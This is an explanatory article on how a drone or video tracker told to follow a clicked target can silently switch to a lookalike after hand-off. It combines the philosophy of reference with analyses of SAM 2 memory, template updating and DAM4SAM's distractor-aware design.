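# How a goal set by pointing can shift to a different target after a person hands over control

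## What it means to give a goal by pointing

People often tell a machine what to work on by pointing. A film-maker taps a runner on a drone's video feed, and an office worker gives a software agent the name of a file. Each picks out one particular thing for the machine to work on instead of describing it. Pointing is convenient because it is easier than describing a thing well enough to tell it from all the others. But the machine then has to keep track of that thing for as long as the job lasts, and it can switch to a different one with no outward sign.

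For example, a drone operator wants to film her sister, one of two cyclists in similar dark jackets riding along a lane. She clicks on her sister in the video feed, and the drone then follows on its own. A few minutes later, the riders pass each other under some trees. When they come out, the drone is following the other cyclist. The picture is still steady and centered on a cyclist, and the box on the screen looks the same as before.

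The click is a *designation*, the single act by which a person picks out the target. A designation can also be a box, outline, name or number. The thing in the world that it picks out, here the sister, is its *referent*. The *hand-off* is the moment after which the system pursues the target without further human input. A *referent switch* occurs when the system starts pursuing a different thing after the hand-off. This happened under the trees, and the switch was *silent* because the system reported no problem.

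### From the intention to the thing followed

Four links connect what the operator wants to the cyclist in the picture: her intention, her designation of a target, the stored model of that target, and the object the drone is now following.

The intention exists only in her head, and the drone receives much less information. In drone maker DJI's programming interface for app developers, a target is a rectangle whose position and size are fractions of the video picture, with (0,0) at the top left and (1,1) at the bottom right. A developer can also set the rectangle's size to zero and send a single point, so the click on the sister arrives as something like (0.42, 0.55). Those two numbers don't identify the target as the sister, or even as a cyclist. Whether the click means the jacket, the rider, or the rider and bicycle together is a separate problem.

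The numbers also hold for only one *frame*, a single still image of the video. A moment later the sister is somewhere else in the picture. A *tracker* is a program that locates a designated target, here the sister, in each new frame. It outputs either a *bounding box*, the smallest rectangle that encloses the object, or a *mask*, which marks the exact pixels that belong to it. To produce either, the tracker has to compare the new frame with a *target model*, the third link.

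Target models commonly mix what the person supplied with what the tracker added later. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) describes the one in SAM 2, a video model that many recent trackers build on. It holds the first frame, with a mask from the user, and the six most recent frames, with masks the tracker made, so one mask in seven comes from the user. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone follower that starts from a reference picture of the target. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and during the flight the program keeps blending in new numbers computed from whatever its box encloses.

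The fourth link is the object in the box. The drone steers to keep that box in the middle of the picture. Sun and colleagues write the whole task as one formula:

$$a_t = \pi(I_t, I_{ref})$$

Here $a_t$ is the drone's movement at time $t$ (its forward, sideways and vertical speed and its rate of turn), $I_t$ is the current camera image, $I_{ref}$ is the reference image from the start, and $\pi$ is the rule that turns images into movements. The formula has no term for what the person wants. Her intention affected the system only once, through $I_{ref}$, and after the hand-off the system compares new images only with its store. SAM 2 can take corrective clicks at any time, but Videnović and colleagues note that in ordinary tracking the user gives prompts only at initialization.

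Commercial drones require the user to confirm the target before they fly after it. In ActiveTrack, DJI's following mode, the user draws a rectangle around the target, and the drone tracks it while hovering in place. The drone starts following only once the user has confirmed that the box is on the right target. (The Mavic Air 2 and the Air 2S require this only in their circling mode.) After that, if the tracking algorithm's confidence falls far enough, the drone stops and either reports the target lost or prompts the user to confirm it again. So the operator is prompted about her sister a second time only when the tracker's confidence falls.

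### Three ways to lose the sister

The operator may touch the other rider at the start, in which case the rest of the system works as designed but on the wrong person. She at least makes this mistake while looking at the screen, and the confirmation step gives her a chance to catch it. She can then stop the mission and draw a new rectangle.

Even if she picks the right rider, the referent can switch later. This usually involves a *distractor*, an object or region that looks like the target, and an *occlusion*, in which something else hides all or part of the target. Videnović and colleagues show SAM 2.1, the updated version of the model, following one zebra among several. When something partly hides that zebra, the tracker drifts to a different one and keeps following it. *Drift* is any movement of the tracker's output off the target, onto the background or another object. The same happens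 in their footage when one fish swims in front of a similar fish.

The third possibility is *goal abandonment*, where the system stops pursuing the goal. In another video, SAM 2.1 follows a bus correctly until something hides it completely, and does not find it again when it reappears. It fails at *re-identification*, which means deciding that something in view now is the same individual as one seen earlier.

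When a system abandons its goal, the operator can usually tell. According to the manual for the Mini 4 Pro drone (DJI, 2023), if the aircraft loses its subject behind an obstacle, it keeps its speed and heading for eight seconds while it tries to re-identify the subject. If it hasn't succeeded within ten seconds, it exits ActiveTrack, its subject-following mode, and the operator can see that it has stopped following. The manual also warns that the subject may be "inadvertently swapped to another subject" when two pass near each other, but it gives no time limit or automatic exit for that case.

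A blank output is not always abandonment. If the sister is behind a barn, the tracker is correct to report no target. *When Trackers Fail (2026)* describes an outside checking program that must distinguish these cases. The program receives early frames with the true target marked and a later frame with the tracker's box, if there is one. It counts a box on a clearly different object as an identity switch or drift if the target is visible elsewhere, and it counts a missing box as an error only if the target is in view.

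### Why a switch is hard to see

From the ground, a drone following the wrong cyclist looks much like one following the right cyclist. When two riders pass each other, they are briefly in nearly the same part of the picture, so the box hardly jumps if it moves from one to the other at that moment. Software smooths out some of this jump. Sun and colleagues, for example, use a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the box's next position from its recent position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement.

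The tracker's confidence is not much more help, and the way researchers measure whether a box is in the right place shows why. They use *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the true box round the sister is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the tracker's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so the overlap is 0.6. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SOI is the Root of All Evil*, count a tracker as on target from 0.6 upward. But riders passing each other may well be 10 pixels apart in the picture, so a box drawn perfectly round the wrong one would also score 0.6 just when a switch is most likely.

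This calculation needs the true box, which a person has drawn for test videos but which doesn't exist for a drone in flight. SAM 2 estimates the overlap instead. For each frame, it proposes three masks, predicts how much each would overlap the unknown true mask, and outputs the one with the highest prediction. A clean outline of the wrong zebra can still get a high predicted overlap.

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing (2026)* gives an example in which peak correlation, a score its alarm can use as a proxy for tracking quality, stayed high while the tracker drifted, and the alarm missed the failure. Two other confidence measures fell in the same example, so monitoring the right measure can reveal drift.

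The problem also occurs in tracking without cameras. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals on an O-RAN ISAC Simulation (2026)* simulates tracking several drones with mobile-phone signals. In about 74% of intervals, two targets shared a single detection. The system's confidence that something was there could be well founded even when it had the wrong drone. The paper therefore attaches a confidence value to each detection but not to the target's identity.

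A switch of target leaves the system's skill intact. When an obstacle hides the target, Sun and colleagues' drone plans a path round the obstacle using the camera image and the position of the box. They sensibly designed the planner to ignore what the target looks like, so that it would work for targets it had not seen in training. As a result, if the box is on the wrong rider, the drone will fly round the barn just as well to keep that rider in view.

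Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the trouble with trackers comes from lookalikes. They ran four leading trackers on LaSOT, a standard collection of test videos, and whenever a tracker drifted off its target, they greyed out the regions competing with the target in the next frame. Scores rose by 2.31 to 4.35 points on a scale of 100. When the masking stopped, the trackers soon drifted again, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these programs match appearances and don't really track identity. That conclusion seems fair, but the title of their paper seems too strong. The trackers started between 70 and 75 points, so removing lookalikes closed only about 9 to 15% of the distance to a perfect score. Lookalikes may account for a larger share, since the masking began only after a drift, but other things clearly go wrong too.

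Simulated flights by Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their drone succeeded in every run in scenes without lookalikes and in 93% of runs in scenes with them. An older system, Follow Anything, succeeded in 90% and 29%. The two sets of scenes were different places, so lookalikes may not account for the whole drop. On a real drone, in harder conditions, the new system succeeded 81.6% of the time and the best rival 18.9%. These success rates don't separate runs that ended on the wrong object, which the operator can't see is a problem, from runs that ended on nothing, which she can.

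### When it is still the same target

The right target has been obvious so far, since the sister remains the sister if she takes off her jacket. But suppose the two riders stop at a café and swap bicycles. An operator who is filming her sister wants the drone to follow the rider, while a mechanic who is filming how a new suspension performs on the lane wants it to follow the bicycle. Both might have clicked on the same pixel. Whether the drone follows the rider or the bicycle after the café, its flight is correct for one of them and a referent switch for the other, and nobody could tell which from the video and the click alone. A race director who clicks on the leader wants the drone to change riders when someone overtakes.

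Even when there is only one object, it can become unclear what counts as the target if that object changes shape. VOST, a set of test videos that Videnović and colleagues use, shows objects that break, tear or take on a completely different form. To score a tracker on a video of a sheet of paper being torn, someone must first decide whether the target is now one half or both. Such videos are hard for trackers. The improved version of SAM 2.1 that Videnović and colleagues built scored 55.4 out of 100 on VOST, compared with 85.5 by the same measure on a collection of long videos.

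The shift is harder to notice when the tracker moves to a part of the target or to a larger object that contains it. In one video the target is a flamingo's head, but SAM 2.1 tends to jump to the beak or spread over the whole body, because it favours regions with well-defined edges and the line between head and neck is faint. This does no harm if the user is counting flamingos, but the tracker has lost the target if the user is studying how the bird moves its head. The checker in *When Trackers Fail* would accept a box around the entire flamingo, because it accepts a box that covers more than half of the target's visible extent.

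## Making the designation and settling what it refers to

The operator clicks on the dark jacket of a person riding a bicycle. The click could refer to the jacket, the rider, or the rider and bicycle together. Aiming more carefully doesn't help, because every pixel of the jacket is also part of the rider.

### Why pointing is ambiguous

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist working out an unfamiliar language whose speakers agree to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The linguist takes the word to mean "rabbit", but the speakers would also agree if it applied to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. The linguist can't decide between these readings by pointing, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of it and to a stage of it. The linguist would have to ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, or whether there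 are one or two of them here. Quine thinks even this falls short, because the linguist must also translate the local words for "same" and "one", and can adjust those translations to suit any of the readings.

Drone designers face an easier problem than Quine's linguist because they share a language with the operator. Quine accepts that within English a further question can separate "bachelor" from "part of a bachelor", and a menu offering "jacket" and "rider" serves much the same purpose. But the ambiguity has more practical consequences for drone designers, because a rider can take off a jacket, while a rabbit always appears with its attached parts.

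Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discusses ostensive definition, which means explaining a word by pointing at an example. If someone points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'", the learner may think "two" is the name of that group of nuts. Saying "This *number* is called 'two'" prevents the mistake, but only if the learner already knows what a number is. Likewise, "This is the king" explains a chess piece only to someone who already knows what a piece in a game is. With a drone, training supplies this background. A model trained on outlines of people and bicycles will match a click to a person or a bicycle, and probably never to a rabbit-stage. Wittgenstein adds that a learner's later use of the word shows how he understood the definition. Similarly, the operator may learn whether her click selected the rider or the jacket only when the two separate.

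In *Dthat* (1978), David Kaplan argues that a speaker's intention helps determine what pointing refers to. When he points at his son, he is also pointing at the boy's jacket, a button on it and the dog standing behind him. If he says "I love that" and means his son, what he says is true, however he feels about the jacket. But intention doesn't always settle the reference. Kaplan imagines that, without his knowledge, someone has replaced the picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that long hung on his wall with one of the politician Spiro Agnew. He points at it without looking and says that it shows one of the century's greatest philosophers. Kaplan thinks he has said this of Agnew's picture, even though he had Carnap's in mind.

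The drone operator can make Kaplan's mistake even while watching the screen. Suppose the video reaches her 0.2 seconds late and the cyclists are riding at 8 metres per second. By the time she sees a frame, they have moved 1.6 metres, about the length of a bicycle. If the program applies her tap to the newest frame, it may select the rider behind.

Kaplan later wrote, in "Afterthoughts", that every new use of a word like "that" or "you" needs a new intention to direct it. Someone who says "you" twice has to keep their attention on the same person, and can hardly be certain that nobody has "pulled the old switcheroo". But in "This student won't pass unless he studies", the speaker doesn't have to point again, because "he" takes its referent from "this student". A tracker has no equivalent of "he", so it has to find the sister again in every frame.

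### How a name can change its referent

A name seems safer than a click because people can pass it on. According to the causal theory of names, which grew out of work by Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan around 1970, a name refers to whatever it was first given to. Each person who learns the name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, but they can be wrong about almost everything else.

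Gareth Evans objected in 1973 with the case of Madagascar. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) retells a simplified version. The name originally referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo picked it up from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but came to believe that the place was an island. His readers meant to use the name as he did. It now refers to the island, although nobody in the chain intended to change what it referred to.

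The actual history is more complicated. *Madagascar revisited* (2014), by John Burgess, places the decisive shift in the 16th century. Michaelson explains that European mapmakers, following Polo, had been drawing a large island labeled "Madagascar" off the east coast of Africa. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon the actual island around 1500, and his crew first called it Saint Lawrence. It got the name on the maps only some time later.

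Evans's own explanation, according to Marc Cohen's course notes, is that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information its users associate with it. In another of his examples, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves a village. Fifty years later a stranger arrives, and the old people mistake him for Turnip. The young people copy them, and eventually the old people die. If the old people passed on very little about the first man, nearly everything the young people associate with "Turnip" comes from the stranger, and the name now refers to him. If they passed on a lot, the young people could still discover that the stranger isn't Turnip.

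The same thing can happen to a target model. After SAM 2 switches from the sister to the other cyclist, its six stored recent masks are soon all of the other cyclist, and only the user's mask from the first frame is still of the sister.

Philosophers disagree about whether "Madagascar" changed its referent. Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues that people had created a new name. Michaelson thinks that a speaker can start a new naming practice without meaning to, and that what happens afterwards determines whether an utterance was a mistake or the start of a new practice. Either account works for a place name, because people today mean the island and everyone understands them. Neither would give a good rule for a drone. Ten minutes of steady flight behind the wrong cyclist doesn't make that cyclist the target, so the operator's original act has to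 keep determining the target in a way that the first use of a place name doesn't have to keep determining its referent.

### How software handles an ambiguous click

*Segment Anything* (2023) introduced SAM, the predecessor of SAM 2. SAM is a promptable segmentation model, which means it draws a mask around whatever a click or box indicates. If such a model has to give a single mask for an ambiguous click, it learns to average the valid answers, so a click on a rider's jacket would produce a mask that fits neither the jacket nor the rider. SAM therefore produces three masks by default, because its developers found that three layers (whole, part and subpart) are often sufficient. It returns only one mask when a user gives more than one prompt, since the extra prompts make the target much less ambiguous.

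As in SAM 2, the three are ranked by predicted intersection over union. A small additional network makes the prediction, and during training its penalty is the squared error

$$(\hat{s} - \mathrm{IoU}(M, M^*))^2$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the predicted score, $M$ is the model's mask and $M^*$ is the correct mask in the training data. So the score reflects how cleanly the model has drawn an outline, and which objects the training masks usually covered. It contains nothing about what this particular operator wants.

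Picking the mask with the top score is still a sensible default. *SAMRefiner* (2025) reports that this generally worked better than asking SAM for a single mask, with every combination of prompts tried. But the default fails when the user wants something unusual. In *An unsupervised approach towards promptable defect segmentation in laser-based additive manufacturing* (2023), researchers looked for pores in 3D-printed samples. The mask of the whole object usually scored highest, often above 0.88, but it covered the sample's entire circular surface, so they couldn't use it. For some samples they used the subpart mask, which typically had the lowest score.

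SAMRefiner found a better way to choose among the candidates for a single prompt, which was to start from a rough mask and prefer the candidate that overlapped it most. Even a careless scribble over the whole rider would show that the target is the rider and not just her jacket. Some trackers also use the rejected candidates to spot distractors.

### Choosing how the operator designates the target

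A designer can ask for more than a click, but each type of input leaves something open.

| Input | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | A spot in one frame | Whether the target is a part or the whole | One tap |
| Box | Rough position and size | Which thing in the box, if there are several | One drag, awkward on a moving target |
| Mask | The exact outline in one frame | Which changes the target can undergo and still count | Tracing, or correcting a proposed outline |
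| Verbal description | Features the target must have | Which one, if several things fit | Finding words that tell the target apart |
| Identifier | One entry in a list | Whether the entry still belongs to the same thing | Knowing the identifier, if the target has one |
| Several views | The target's look from different sides | Lookalikes that match in every view | Several pictures or clicks |
| Negative example | One thing that is not the target | Everything else | One more click for each lookalike |

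In early tests, SAM performed clearly better with boxes than with points. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), the best results came from drawing a separate box round each part of an object, which gave an average overlap of 0.65. The researchers always took SAM's highest-scoring mask, and results ranged from near-perfect on well-defined objects to very poor on ambiguous ones. *Segment anything, from space?* (2023) also found boxes the most informative on overhead images, and single points the least. Adding points steadily improved the results, and with ten of them SAM reached an overlap of at least 0.75 on six of ten test sets. Ten taps are reasonable for someone labelling a satellite photograph, but they would take the operator too long when the targets are moving cyclists.

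A correct mask of the target in the first frame doesn't guarantee good tracking. Trackers in a 2025 contest started with one, and the winner scored 39.89 out of 100 on videos full of occlusions and reappearances (Liu, Ding and colleagues, *LSVOS 2025 Challenge Report*, 2025). The winner of a similar contest in 2026 scored 88.45 (Liu, Ding and colleagues, *Report of the 5th PVUW Challenge*, 2026). The contests used different test videos and different measures of boundary accuracy, so the gap between the scores doesn't show how much trackers improved.

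Descriptions have become much more usable. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a successor to SAM 2 that accepts short phrases and example images and doubled the performance of earlier systems at finding everything that matches a concept. The model still struggles with terms outside the domains it learned. A click nearly always lands on something, but a description can fit nothing in view. The 2026 contest tested this with descriptions of how a target moves, some of which matched nothing in the video. The final score averaged mask accuracy with two measures of how well a program tells real targets from missing ones. The second-placed team used two large commercial models to check whether the target was there, and returned a blank only if both checks came back negative.

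The winning team in that event used a language model to choose the video frame that showed the target most clearly and to describe the target more precisely. A tracker then followed the target forwards and backwards from that frame. This works on a recording, but an operator in mid-flight can't use a frame that the camera hasn't taken yet.

Programs can also collect extra views on their own. One team's program in the 2026 contest searched later frames for objects of the target's type, compared them with flipped and rotated copies of the original picture, and gave the best matches to the tracker as additional masks. This saves the operator work, but she doesn't approve the new masks, and a mistaken match would give the tracker a picture of the wrong cyclist.

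Building a system that can use "not that one" to distinguish two similar cyclists is harder than it sounds. *CASE* (2026) describes a method that puts example images and a new image on one canvas for SAM 3 to segment. Feeding negative examples directly into that method can make the masks worse and even suppress the target, perhaps because a lookalike shares most of the target's features. CASE instead uses positive and negative examples together to define what to include and exclude.

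An identifier prevents confusion with lookalikes. If the sister carries a radio tag, the drone can follow her without relying on her appearance. But it is then following the tag, so if she leaves her jacket on a café chair with the tag in the pocket, the drone will stay over the chair.

### This rider, or whoever is in front

When a race director tells a drone to "follow the leader", he may mean the woman who is leading now, or whoever is leading at any moment. Let $L(t)$ be the rider in front at time $t$, with the director handing over control at time 0. The first goal is to follow $L(0)$ for the whole race, and the second is to follow $L(t)$ as it changes. If someone overtakes her, the drone should keep following her under the first goal but switch to the new leader under the second.

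Kaplan invented the word "dthat" to mark this difference. "Dthat spy" means the person who is in fact the spy, even when we consider situations in which someone else is the spy. The ordinary phrase "the spy" can pick out a different person in each situation. Kaplan notes that the two phrases always refer to the same person in the situation where someone utters them. In the race, $L(0)$ and $L(t)$ are the same rider at $t = 0$, so a confirmation screen that only shows the right rider in a box can't reveal which goal the drone has.

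Software tends to favour one kind of goal or the other. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) contrasts SAM 2, in which a user marks a particular object with a point, box or mask, with SAM 3, which takes the word "apple" and finds every apple in a picture. Given "cyclist in a dark jacket", SAM 3 would return both riders on the lane.

A program can also change the goal from following the individual a user marked to finding whatever fits a description. For some difficult targets, the winner with 88.45 points had a language model write a description from the first frame and then search each later frame for a match. The team partly guarded against this change by comparing the search result with the original picture whenever the result disagreed with the tracker.

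### Confirming the target

DJI's confirmation step can catch a tap on the wrong rider, but it doesn't show whether the drone will follow the sister or her bicycle, because the box around her looks the same in both cases.

The operator taps while the drone hovers. The program corrects for the delay by applying the tap to the frame she was looking at, and gets three masks. Suppose their scores are 0.94 for the jacket, 0.91 for the rider and 0.88 for the rider with her bicycle. The program carries all three outlines forward to the live picture, and the operator chooses the rider. If it had taken the top score, it would have followed the jacket. It then highlights the other cyclist as a possible lookalike, and she marks him or her "not this one". Since a negative example can also suppress the target, the program redraws the outline of her sister, the rider, and shows it again.

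The remaining choices are about what to follow later, which an outline can't show. The program prompts the operator to choose whether it should follow the rider or the bicycle if they separate, and whether it should stay with this rider if another one overtakes. Both choices are versions of the linguist's question about whether this is the same gavagai as that one. The operator answers "rider" and "stay", while the race director would answer "change" to the second. The program saves the frame, the chosen outline and the answers so that later checks can use a record that a person has approved.

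All this might take ten seconds, in which the cyclists would cover 80 metres, so it is best to do it before they set off. More questions would take longer and still not cover everything. Wittgenstein compares a chain of definitions to a road on which one can always build another house. The designer can only ask about what is likely to happen on this flight, and even a good answer doesn't help the drone recognize anyone. If the sister takes off her jacket at the café, the operator's answer still settles whom to follow, but the saved picture no longer looks much like her.

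## How a tracker carries the designation forward

A tracker could cope with the missing jacket by repeatedly saving the newest view of the sister, so that its target model changes as her appearance does. But the tracker takes each new view from wherever its own box is. If the box is on the other cyclist, it saves a picture of the other cyclist and can learn the wrong target. A target model that never changes avoids this problem, but it loses a target whose appearance changes. Designers have been looking for a good compromise for more than twenty years.

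### Updating a saved picture

Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2004), in *The Template Update Problem*, worked with a very simple target model, a *template*, which is a small picture of the object cut out of the first frame. In each later frame, the tracker shifts, turns and resizes the template until it matches the image as closely as possible. To measure the mismatch, it subtracts the template from the image pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up:

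$$p_n = \arg\min_p \sum_{x \in T_n} \left[ I_n(W(x;p)) - T_n(x) \right]^2$$

Here $I_n$ is frame $n$, $T_n$ is the current template and $x$ is a pixel in it. $W(x;p)$ is where that pixel lands in the frame when the template has position, angle and size $p$. The tracker outputs the best fit, $p_n$, for that frame. The template update problem is how to choose the next template, $T_{n+1}$.

The tracker can keep the first template throughout, but the object eventually stops looking like it. Or it can cut a new template from every frame, at the spot where it just found the object, but then small errors add up. If the tracker is slightly too far to the right, the new template includes a sliver of background on one side, and in the next frame the tracker matches that off-center picture and adds another error. An error of 0.2 pixels per frame, always in the same direction, would move a box by 40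 pixels in 200 frames, the full width of the sister's box in the earlier example.

In the method Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker propose, the tracker first finds the object with the recent template. Starting from that position, it aligns the image with the original template from the first frame, which gives a corrected position $p_n^*$. If the two positions are close, it cuts the new template at $p_n^*$. If they are far apart, something has probably gone wrong, so it keeps the template it had.

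The computer uses the recent template to find a good starting point, then the original template to determine the exact position. It needs a good starting point because it searches by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, and can get stuck at a poor match nearby. If the computer could find the best match perfectly, the recent template would add nothing.

Matthews and colleagues tried all three methods on a 972-frame video of a car. The tracker lost the car after frame 312 when it used a fixed template, and had drifted off the car by around frame 200 when it took a fresh template in every frame. It followed the car to the end when it used realignment. This is only one video, although they call it typical. They also shifted the starting position at random, 50 times for each frame, and the realigning tracker returned to the car far more often than the fixed-template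 tracker.

Realignment works well against a slow slide, but it would help much less with two cyclists in similar jackets. If the box has already jumped to the other rider, the original template will probably line up well with that rider's jacket too, so the two positions agree and the tracker accepts the update. If the sister takes off her jacket, the original template no longer fits her, so the positions are likely to disagree and the tracker stops updating when an update would help most.

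### Forgetting at a fixed rate

A tracker can also blend each new view into its model a little at a time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking*, describe the choice as it stood then. Most trackers of the kind they studied never updated their model, which made them fast, while a few used a running average:

$$M_t = (1-\eta)\,M_{t-1} + \eta\,x_t$$

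$M_t$ is the target model after frame $t$, $x_t$ is what the tracker has just found in its box, and $\eta$ is the update rate.

Suppose the rate is 0.05 and the box jumps to the other cyclist. Each frame keeps 95% of the previous model, so the share left from before the jump is $0.95^k$ after $k$ frames, or 49% after 14 frames and 10% after 45. At 30 frames a second, the other cyclist makes up half of the model after about half a second and nine-tenths after a second and a half. By then, even if the sister rides right next to the other cyclist, she could be the worse match for the model.

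A lower rate delays this. At 0.005, the model takes 138 frames, or 4.6 seconds, to lose half of its old content, but it also takes 4.6 seconds to get halfway to the sister's new look after she takes off her jacket. The rate only sets how fast the model changes, and the formula has no term that distinguishes a changed sister from a different person. The operator's contribution fades even with perfect tracking. At the higher rate, her first frame makes up only a tenth of the model after 45 frames.

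Zhu and colleagues tried to make the model more selective with DaSiamRPN, a tracker that scores each object in view by its similarity to the target, then subtracts part of the object's average similarity to known distractors. Suppose the sister matches her template at 0.80 and the other rider matches it at 0.82, so a plain comparison would choose the wrong person. The sister matches the stored picture of the distractor at 0.60, and the other rider matches it at 0.95. If the tracker subtracts half of the similarity to the distractor, the sister scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and the other rider scores about 0.35.

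The tracker collects its distractors without the operator's help, by listing everything that strongly resembles the target except the object it has selected. This works well as long as the selection is right. If the box is on the other cyclist, the sister goes on the list, and the tracker starts subtracting similarity to her. On a set of long drone videos, DaSiamRPN beat the previous best tracker by 35.9% in relative terms, but it also searched a wider area whenever it lost its target, so the gain can't all be attributed to the subtraction.

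### The memory of SAM 2

SAM 2, introduced in the paper *SAM 2* (2024), stores separate frames instead of blending them into one picture. When a new frame arrives, a network called the image encoder turns it into *features*, lists of numbers that describe what each patch of the picture looks like. The features don't depend on what the target is. The model compares these features with the frames in its memory, each stored with a mask of the target. Patches that resemble the target in those frames then stand out from patches that resemble the background.

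A decoder turns the result into the three candidate masks and predicts whether the target is in the picture. The model combines the top-scoring mask with the frame's features and stores the result as a new memory. From then on, the model uses its own prediction as evidence of what the target looks like.

Each new frame replaces the oldest of the six recent ones, while the user's frame always stays. At 30 frames a second, new frames replace all six within 0.2 seconds of a switch, and the user's frame is then the only one left with a mask on the sister. The model also keeps short summaries of the target's appearance, which go back a little further.

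This is still safer than a running average, because the operator's frame never fades, but that frame's share of the influence isn't fixed. The comparison gives more weight to memories that resemble the current picture, and six views from the last fifth of a second usually resemble it more than the operator's frame from ten minutes ago.

The quick turnover causes a different problem when the target is out of sight. Videnović and colleagues note that SAM 2 stores a frame even when its mask is empty. If the sister rides behind a barn for one second, 30 frames without her pass through the memory, and all six places for recent frames then hold pictures of the barn. They attribute SAM 2.1's failure to find the bus again to this storing of frames without the target.

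A person can correct the tracker's memory by clicking on a later frame. Clicked frames go into their own queue, so recent frames don't push them out. In an example from *SAM 2*, the model loses the tongue it is tracking, and a single click in a later frame recovers it. A separate image model and tracker would need several clicks because they would have to start over.

Annotators often made such corrections when they used SAM 2 to label its own training videos, editing 19% of the frames. A second group then checked whether every finished track had stayed on its object. Many of the edits probably just tidied an outline. Still, a drone operator can't correct nearly one frame in five, and she won't click at all if the picture looks fine to her.

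### Keeping frames that show the lookalike

Videnović and colleagues built DAM4SAM, an improved version of SAM 2.1. It needs no new training because it changes only which frames go into the memory. Three of the memory's seven places form a *recent-appearance memory*, which records how the target looks now. The other four form a *distractor-resolving memory*, which holds the user's frame and three frames that show the target together with something it could be confused with.

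The recent-appearance memory always includes the newest frame, but otherwise stores only every fifth one, since neighboring frames are nearly identical. It also skips any frame with an empty mask. The frames where the barn hides the sister are therefore never stored, and the last views of her are still in memory when she comes out on the other side.

DAM4SAM finds frames for its distractor-resolving memory by using the two candidate masks that SAM 2 would discard. Videnović and colleagues noticed that one of these masks often already covers a distractor shortly before the tracker jumps to it. The program therefore draws one box around the chosen mask and another around the chosen mask together with the largest connected piece of a rejected one. If the first box has less than 70% of the area of the second, the program treats the rejected mask as a sign of a distractor.

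Suppose the chosen mask covers the sister, and its box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with an area of 4,000 square pixels. A rejected mask covers the other cyclist, whose box is the same size and starts 20 pixels to the right of hers. A box around both is 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels. The ratio of the first area to the second is 0.4, so the frame qualifies. If the rejected mask had covered only the sister's jacket, the box around both masks would have been the same as the sister's box, and the ratio would have been 1.

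A rejected mask that covers both the rider and her bicycle can also push the ratio below 0.7. This helps because the stored frame then shows the rider as the target and the bicycle as background, as the operator chose. With the flamingo, DAM4SAM treated part of the neck as a distractor in this way and stayed on the head.

A frame with a lookalike in it helps only if the mask is on the right object, so DAM4SAM stores such a frame only when tracking seems stable. The predicted overlap must be above 0.8, and the area of the mask must be within 20% of its median over the last ten frames. These tests catch a mask that suddenly swells to cover both riders, but they would miss a clean switch between two riders of the same size, since a neat outline of the wrong rider can pass both. The method therefore depends on storing a good frame before the switch.

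### How much these frames help

Videnović and colleagues also built a set of test videos called DiDi, short for "distractor-distilled". They thought standard collections contained too many easy videos, which hid the differences between trackers. They started with 808 videos from existing collections and used an image network called DINOv2 to compare every part of each frame with the target. A frame counted as containing distractors if the area outside the target that closely resembled it was more than half as large as the matching area inside it. They kept the 180 videos in which at least a third of the frames met this test. These videos average about 1,500 frames.

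This method has the advantage of not depending on which videos SAM 2 failed on. But it measures the area that looks like the target and doesn't count individuals. A patch of similar background can qualify a video as easily as a second zebra, so a DiDi score doesn't purely measure how well a tracker tells individuals apart.

The team then added the parts of DAM4SAM one at a time and tested each version on DiDi. *Robustness* is the share of frames in which the tracker follows the target, *accuracy* is the average overlap with the true box in those frames, and *quality* combines the two.

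| Memory | Quality | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1, unchanged | 0.649 | 0.720 | 0.887 |
| Skips frames with an empty mask | 0.665 | 0.723 | 0.903 |
| Also stores only every fifth frame | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.914 |
| Adds a second memory for frames with reliable tracking, with or without a distractor | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.932 |
| Adds a second memory for frames with a distractor, reliable or not | 0.644 | 0.691 | 0.913 |
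| Adds a second memory for frames that pass both tests (DAM4SAM) | 0.694 | 0.727 | 0.944 |

The full version cut the share of frames in which the tracker failed from 11.3% to 5.6%. About two-fifths of the gain in quality came from leaving out empty and repetitive frames, a change that has little to do with lookalikes. The rest came from the distractor-resolving memory, but only with both tests in place. When the program stored frames with distractors without checking whether tracking was reliable, quality fell to 0.644, worse than unmodified SAM 2.1. Videnović and colleagues explain that a bad mask of the target can look like a sign of a distractor, so the program stores the bad mask and the error grows.

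Giving the tracker more memory didn't help either. On another set of test videos, its average overlap was 0.792 with the standard three slots in each changeable part of its memory, and 0.749 and 0.759 with two larger memories.

Some mistakes don't come from the tracker's memory. DAM4SAM's mask sometimes spreads from part of an object to the whole of it. SAM 2 made the same mistake on one such frame when Videnović and colleagues gave it only the first frame and its correct mask for reference. In another video, DAM4SAM followed a white rabbit for nearly half the sequence, then lost it against an avalanche. The researchers think a person would also find the rabbit hard to track there.

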